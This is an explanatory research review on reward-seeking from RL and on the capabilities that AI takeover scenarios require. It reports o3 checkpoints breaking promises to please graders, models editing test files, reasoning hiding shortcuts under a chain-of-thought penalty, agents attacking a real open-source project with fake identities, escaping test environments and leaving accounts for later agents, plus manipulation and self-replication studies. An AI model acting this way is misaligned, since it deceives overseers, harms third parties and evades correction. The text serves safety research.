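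To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three other sets of tasks, it rated the user-pleasing version as slightly favouring the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training of that version.

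They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and not safety, so none of the checkpoints was a finished product. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three choices of style, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints just absorbed documents better.

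Preferences about loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested a case where honesty conflicted with finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
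|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

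The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. Documents saying that the grader favoured completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, while documents saying that the grader favoured honesty made it much more honest. A reward-seeking model can behave well, but its good behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to favour, and could disappear when it expects that no grader is checking or that the grader is easily fooled.

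### How far the o3 result reaches

This is better evidence of a general motive than anything from emergent misalignment, because the researchers changed a belief and the model's behaviour changed as a result. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but smaller and mixed on more realistic agentic exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The test also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being retrained by its developers.

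The result also does not meet the standard Turner set for changing his mind. He asked for a model that tampers with its reward instead of doing the task, but the o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to do the task.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. Sensitivity to the grader did not increase in the way it had in o3. Olmo's training may have been too different to produce the effect, or the fake documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues warn that they needed many attempts to get reliable results, so a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method failed. So far, the trend has been found only in o3's training run.

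The method did give a positive result on models from outside the project. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with RL on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

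Editing a test file doesn't teach a model anything about loops and comprehensions, and the fake documents never mentioned the cheat, so a narrow habit of changing test files can't explain the increase, at least for gpt-oss-120b. But Kimi K2.5 learned much the same cheat and showed a smaller effect, so two models can acquire very different amounts of the motive, if it is one, from similar cheats. Redwood had independently got the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

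### Why varied training may favour a general strategy

If reward-seeking grows during RL, something in the training must favour it over local tricks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring such pressures. Trait Selection Decomposition breaks down the change in how common a trait is during RL into the training pressures that cause it. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about which traits will spread with quantities that researchers can compare and test. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

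Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Both earn the same score, and each training round in which a strategy works multiplies its weight by 1.1. After 100 rounds in that environment, both have grown about 13,800-fold, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the developer instead spreads the 100 rounds evenly over ten environments, each with its own equally common trick, each trick works in only ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking works in all 100 rounds and still grows 13,800-fold, so it ends up about five times as common as any one of the tricks.

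That outcome depends on how well reward-seeking carries over between environments and how common it is at the start. If a round of training in one environment has only half as much effect on reward-seeking in the others, reward-seeking grows about 190-fold and each trick remains about 14 times as common as reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model, presented in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. The boundary where it begins to dominate is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

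Developers usually correct narrow faults by varying the training, but this can fail against a general motive to seek reward. A model that has learned to exploit one set of tests loses points when the tests change. A reward-seeking model adapts to the new tests, and if it judges the graders correctly, it scores as well as a model that is motivated to do what its developers intend, so more variety gives training no way to penalise it.

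The o3 experiment fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because later checkpoints had more training and nobody compared runs with the same amount of training but different amounts of variety. That comparison would also help explain the Olmo result if Olmo's RL was much narrower than o3's.

### What a model's written reasoning can hide

What models write before they act does not always reveal their motives. Some checkpoints from the o3 run do state their motives plainly. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, a block of data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model chooses to satisfy the grader. But in tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted for the grader without mentioning it.

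Training can widen that difference, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while the features of solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

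If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 by the end. The model failed to mention about 11 of the original 100, compared with 46 of the 126, so silent cheating roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because penalising certain words makes them rarer through the same reweighting that makes flattery more common. The accident is weak evidence that the model wanted to deceive, but it shows that a drop in talk about cheating is not evidence that the motive has changed.

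Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found different internal patterns for environments that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew during training. When its researchers pushed the model's activity away from the pattern that represents the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Unlike a remark in a transcript, this shows that the representation influenced the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model would pursue the grader's approval outside training.

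### A motive, a bundle of habits or a character

A general motive would best explain why o3 and the test-editing models changed their coding style to suit the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect one. Reward is a simple goal, and a model that pursues it needs no extra reasoning to see why it should score well. But the same argument supports other goals closely tied to success in training, so apparent evidence for reward-seeking may instead be evidence for one of those goals.

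A bundle of habits fits the uneven results better than a general motive does. Greenblatt sees today's models this way, and the weak result on agentic coding, the small effect in Kimi K2.5 and the failure to replicate on Olmo are all consistent with his view. But a habit can be flexible, such as checking what the tests measure, and a model that applied this one in enough settings would be hard to tell from one that wanted a high score. The difference would matter most when no test was apparent, because the habit would not apply, while a model that wanted reward might look for a way to get it.

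A third reading is that the training changes which character the model plays. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes earlier training as selecting a helpful assistant character from the many kinds of writer a model can imitate. It says RL can pull the model away from that character, because RL uses a great deal of computing on material unlike the pretraining text. A model that practises writing insecure code without saying so may become more likely to write as a careless or malicious person would, and such a person might also flatter people or lie to a customer. The title of *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues cite, expresses this view.

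The character reading explains inoculation well. Someone who cuts corners with permission is not a cheat, so the model has less reason to adopt a cheat's character. The reading also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model's state before narrow training partly predicts where it will misbehave afterwards, since the character would have to come from what the model had already learned. It explains the o3 checkpoints less well. A dishonest character would presumably break promises whatever the grader rewarded, but the late checkpoint became honest in 91% of cases when it believed that honesty would score well.

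The readings probably apply to different kinds of training. Imitating a modest number of bad answers, as Hu's models did, seems to change a model's character more than its aims. Long RL against automatic graders seems more likely to make a model sensitive to the grader. This division is a guess that fits the results so far, since nobody has followed one model through both kinds of training and measured all three signs.

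Good behaviour can spread as well. OpenAI used RL to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and alignment improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training and under adversarial pressure. That supports the optimists, because it means a developer doesn't have to correct every fault separately. But a reward-seeking model would also do well on alignment benchmarks if it recognised them, and OpenAI acknowledges that current models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of such benchmarks.

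### Whether any model has acquired a drive for usage

No published study shows a language model with a lasting drive to increase its usage. Chai selected replies that kept people talking, but did not look for the same tendency elsewhere. Williams and colleagues trained models for high ratings and found habits that carried over to one similar setting but not to another. Højmark and colleagues tested models' sensitivity to graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, but not to session length or whether users return daily.

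The evidence for reward-seeking even counts somewhat against the forum writer's prediction. A reward-seeking model would pursue usage only as long as it believed that the grader counted usage. The company could therefore change what the model pursued by changing how it was scored, at least until the model could control the score itself.

Varied training also makes a general drive for usage less likely. Keeping people talking might be rewarded in open-ended chat, but it earns no reward on a maths problem or a coding task with automatic tests. In a model trained on all of these, a drive for usage would be one of the local tricks, strengthened only in chat, while reward-seeking would be strengthened in every environment. The forum writer's story is therefore more plausible for a companion app that trains its model on little except engagement than for ChatGPT or Claude.

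A model might still develop a drive to increase usage by learning to play a character. Fiction and online conversation contain many needy friends and jealous lovers, and a developer who rewarded clinging replies might teach a model to act like one. Such a character would try to keep people from leaving whether or not anyone was scoring the conversation, which is closer to the forum writer's fear than reward-seeking is. Researchers could test for this by training a model on engagement alone and then giving it tasks where nobody measures engagement, but none has reported doing so.

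## Which capabilities the later stages need and which exist now

If a company accidentally trained a model with a drive to increase its own usage, the harm the model could do would depend on how many of the remaining steps in the forum writer's story it could carry out. The story has roughly seven steps, starting with an over-agreeable reply and ending with a machine that outcompetes people for resources.

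| Step | Ability it needs | Newest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring replies that raise the proxy | Writing replies that vary | Deployed chatbots and small experimental models have done it |
| Spotting susceptible users | Reading cues in a chat or in stored notes | An 8-billion-parameter model learned it in simulation |
| Keeping up a strategy across sessions | Memory, or notes that a later session can find | In July 2026 agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind |
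| Acting through tools, money or accounts | Operating software over long tasks | Agents have attacked real companies and projects, with many failures |
| Seeing that resources or other AIs would serve the goal | A broad picture of the world, used in planning | Agents have done this for tasks that people assigned |
| Persisting against correction | Carrying on after people object or intervene | An agent continued after one person objected, but its operators shut it down within an hour of noticing |
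| Prevailing over organised human opposition | Beating governments, companies and the public when they act together | None |

A model needs the ability, the inclination and the opportunity to take any of these steps. The opportunity might be an internet connection or a user who trusts it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes a similar distinction in *Investigating models for misalignment* between tests of what models can do and tests of whether they will misbehave when they get the chance. It considers the second kind much harder.

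### Carlsmith's three properties

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives three conditions for how capable a system must be before its bad goals threaten everyone. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military or political strategy, and persuasion. A system can meet this condition while being poor at everything else, so it doesn't need to be superintelligent. Carlsmith sets the threshold low on purpose and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

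The second condition is agentic planning, which means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo qualifies because it looks ahead on the board to choose its moves. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify on that basis, because it isn't using the plan to get anything. The objectives can be short-lived, and the system doesn't have to plan all the time.

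The third capability is strategic awareness, which means the system models the world broadly enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. A system passes Carlsmith's test if it could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person, and use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go.

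A chatbot could foster dependence without meeting any of the three conditions. They matter for the later steps because, as Carlsmith explains, a system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist attempts to stop it. People therefore have a good chance of noticing and containing the problem.

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Today's agents clearly plan, and a chat model can discuss the consequences of its own shutdown, but it is less clear how much agents use such knowledge. An agent that opens an account because its task requires one has gained a little power, but that is very different from planning to stay in operation. Advanced capability, the third property, is the hardest to judge because models do far better on some kinds of work than on others.

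### How much work an agent can do alone

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time an agent can work unsupervised, because it measures task difficulty and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

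According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report estimated that the best public models could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50% success, with a plausible range of 5 to 61 hours. For 80% success, the estimate was about an hour and a half. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models could probably complete tasks of 16 hours or more with 50% success and tasks of three to four hours with 80% success.

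These figures are already old, and the test is becoming too easy to measure the newest models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set of tasks had relatively few that the latest models could not do, and it now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The newest model it lists is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May. Later models probably have longer horizons, but nobody has a good figure for them.

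For a plan with many steps, the 80% horizon matters more than the 50% one. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each as hard as a 90-minute task, and the model succeeds at each 80% of the time. It completes all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If it can try each step up to three times without anyone noticing the failures, its chance of success rises to 99.2% per step and 92% for the whole plan. Whether a model could carry out a long plan against its overseers therefore depends heavily on whether they notice its failed attempts.

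Retrying probably helps less than that calculation suggests, because failures tend to recur on the same tasks. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The scores are still only a proxy for success. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

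Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them with a program. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

The test's human times are closer to a new hire's or freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the project well. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do an experienced professional's day of work. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so a long horizon in software is weak evidence of how well a model could negotiate or run a business.

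These limits matter for Cotra's scenario, which depends on AI speeding up AI research. A model that does well on clearly specified machine-learning tasks may still struggle with research whose success is hard to define. A takeover plan would be at least as messy and would depend on how people reacted.

To survive being switched off, a model would also have to obtain money and computers and keep copies of itself running. UK AISI's RepliBench, from April 2025, tested these abilities with 20 families of tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored above 50% in 15 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. By the end of 2025, UK AISI reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Both results predate the current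 models, which can probably do more. However, passing separate tests is easier than completing the whole sequence while someone is trying to stop it.

### Changing what people believe and do

The usage story relies on manipulation more than on software skills. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group instead read cards that argued for one side.

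The researchers counted uses of eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The second figure is more worrying for the usage story because it suggests that a model with a goal will sometimes manipulate people without being told to.

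More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. One version manipulated more than three times as often as the other, but their effects did not differ significantly. In the finance task, both versions also got more people to risk a small bonus on their chosen investment. In the health task, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a model that seems harmless in one country might not be harmless in another.

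Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and paid human persuaders. The models' main advantage was the amount of factual information in their replies, and tailoring messages to the individual added little. In short written conversations, AI may already have reached Carlsmith's standard for persuasion. But he has in mind persuasion that brings significant power, and getting a stranger to give up part of a three-dollar bonus is far short of that. Each participant also had only one conversation with the model, so the study doesn't test whether a model can keep up a strategy across sessions.

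### The July 2026 attack on an open-source project

The clearest evidence of agents acting through accounts comes from a UK AISI test in late July 2026, which measured how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the challenge in 10 of the 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

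In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

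Another incident during the same test is more relevant to the third step in the table. One agent left messages on a public website offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. No agent had to remember anything, because the messages preserved the strategy. Limiting a model's memory may therefore not prevent it from pursuing something over many sessions if it can write where later copies can read.

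UK AISI attributes the agent's actions to the task itself. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. No one had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to.

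The incident shows that a current model will pursue other people's accounts, trust and help when they look useful for its task. It is not evidence of a drive for usage. The agents were trying to get a hidden piece of data, a task that ends once an agent has it, whereas usage has no end point because there could always be another user or another hour of conversation. A model with a drive for usage could presumably apply the same skills to increasing it.

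### Who gave the agents their opportunity

In July 2026 agents from several companies attacked real systems, but they got the opportunity in different ways. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment on their own and then broke into Hugging Face. UK AISI's agents didn't escape, because UK AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Anthropic disclosed four more incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had given it a real connection.

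News reports tend to treat these cases as alike. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. That description is accurate for OpenAI, but in Anthropic's four cases the agents needed no skill to get out because the test environments were already open. Anthropic's cases are still evidence of what the models could and would do once they were connected.

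Public versions of these models have filters that the testers had turned off, so ordinary users are less likely to see such behaviour. But opportunity is the easiest of the three conditions to change by accident, because a company can create it with one wrong network setting, even if the model hasn't improved.

### What the follow-up tests say about inclination

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the maintainer a simulated "persona", so it is unclear whether it thought it was attacking a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model usually agreed, when asked directly,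 that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits.

The model also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found was in favour of carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and think the model was probably trying to finish its assigned task, though they admit the motive is hard to analyse.

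Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made Mythos 5 attack much less often. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is alarming after such a plain instruction, but it stopped in the other 22. So the model usually obeyed a direct order even when it had ignored strong evidence of harm. An agent determined to resist correction would not have behaved like this unless it was hiding its aims. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

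Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. When a model didn't try, they read its reasoning to see why it had stopped.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
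| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models with a 0% attack rate differed in why they didn't attack. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the attack were easier, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself. The attack rate alone doesn't distinguish a model that is unable to attack from one that is unwilling.

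The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 may show that a developer can remove the inclination and keep the ability, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

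In a separate analysis, UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, but more capable models did not try more often. It concludes that the tendency depends on training methods as well as ability. In the simulated challenges, however, attacks became more frequent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The two findings are compatible because a weak model can try to cheat but can't complete a complicated attack, so measured attacks can rise with ability even if the inclination to cheat stays the same.

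Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four earlier frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Sabotage would have meant spoiling the assigned work, whereas the agents in July broke rules to complete theirs. Together, the results suggest that current models are much more inclined to break rules to complete a task than to sabotage it.

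### Where the companies draw their lines

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework that lists dangerous levels of ability and what the company will do when a model approaches them. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the contents depend on the version's date.

| Framework | Manipulation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for misuse that could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | Thresholds for automating AI research and for reasoning that could undermine human control |
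| OpenAI, April 2025 | No threshold | Thresholds for AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy and self-replication are subjects of research |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No separate threshold | Concerns about sabotage by a widely trusted model and about greatly accelerated AI research |

The companies disagree most about manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in 2025, a few months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework. OpenAI deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political use. Having a threshold gives Google DeepMind a reason to run experiments like the one with Gemini 3 Pro. However, the threshold concerns severe, large-scale harm, so a chatbot that made 2% of its users more dependent could stay well below it.

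European law has a similar gap. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Their study also counts an attempt to manipulate someone as a harm, even if it fails, because it bypasses the person's judgement.

The thresholds for autonomy are closer to each other and to the takeover story. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement includes achieving a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for months. The sabotage that concerns Anthropic requires less ability, since it involves a model that people already rely on and that has access to sensitive systems. Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision also dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, so the company may now continue after a model passes a threshold.

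None of the three frameworks sets a threshold for engagement. A model could drift a long way towards keeping people talking without crossing any threshold they do set, so a company's statement that its model is below all of them is no evidence that the model hasn't drifted in this way.

### Which steps need superintelligence

The first five steps don't need superintelligence on any of the accounts. Models far from superintelligent have taken the first two in experiments and have at least started the next three while pursuing assigned tasks. The forum writer is therefore right that drift could begin, and could hurt people, without superintelligence.

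How much capability a model needs to persist against correction depends on who is correcting it. To continue after a stranger on a website objects, an agent only needs to keep trying and open a second account. The developer is much harder to resist because it controls the computers the model runs on. Once UK AISI's security team noticed the July attack, staff ended every run within an hour. A model could get around this with exceptional ability, or with help from people who depend on it or profit from it and don't want it switched off. GPT-4o came back within days, without having to do anything, because people who liked it complained.

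The accounts differ most on the last step. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to win through superintelligence. Carlsmith's scenario requires only systems that beat the best humans at a few powerful tasks, though it also requires that enough of them fail, that the failures are severe enough, and that people don't correct them. In 2021 he put the chance of the whole chain happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at over 10%. Cotra's Alex doesn't begin as a superintelligence, but by the time it takes over, its copies have done research that people can no longer follow, so together they may amount to one. Gradual disempowerment mostly avoids the last step, because people would have handed over their influence before organising any opposition.

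The usage story has no good explanation for this stage. The forum writer emphasises how fast AI systems could talk to one another, but producing text quickly would not help a model keep control of a data centre when the power company cuts it off. The story needs either the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's account or the compliant institutions in the gradual disempowerment account to reach its ending.

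### Whether many weaker systems add up to a strong one

Perhaps no single model needs to pass the threshold. Carlsmith allows an advanced system to consist of many smaller ones working together, and even its planning can emerge from parts that don't plan. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Using many agents makes a search much more likely to succeed. If each of 300 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a weakness, there is a 95% chance that at least one finds it (1 − 0.99^300). But if each also has an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. A large group therefore helps when one success is enough, but hurts when one mistake would ruin the attempt. Taking power from people who are on their guard involves more tasks that one mistake would ruin than winning a hacking challenge does.

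Copies of one model also share blind spots, so if one copy always fails at a step, a thousand copies may all fail at it. This would be less of a problem for groups of different models, but they would have less reason to trust one another. Adding members to a group can make up for a lack of speed, persistence or luck more easily than it can supply an idea that no member is able to come up with.

The agents in July also had the advantage of all working on the same challenge, so one agent's account was useful to the next. A drive for usage might not give agents the same reason to help each other. If training rewarded each copy for the time its own user spent with it, two copies in rival companion apps would compete for the same person's time, and neither would gain by helping the other.
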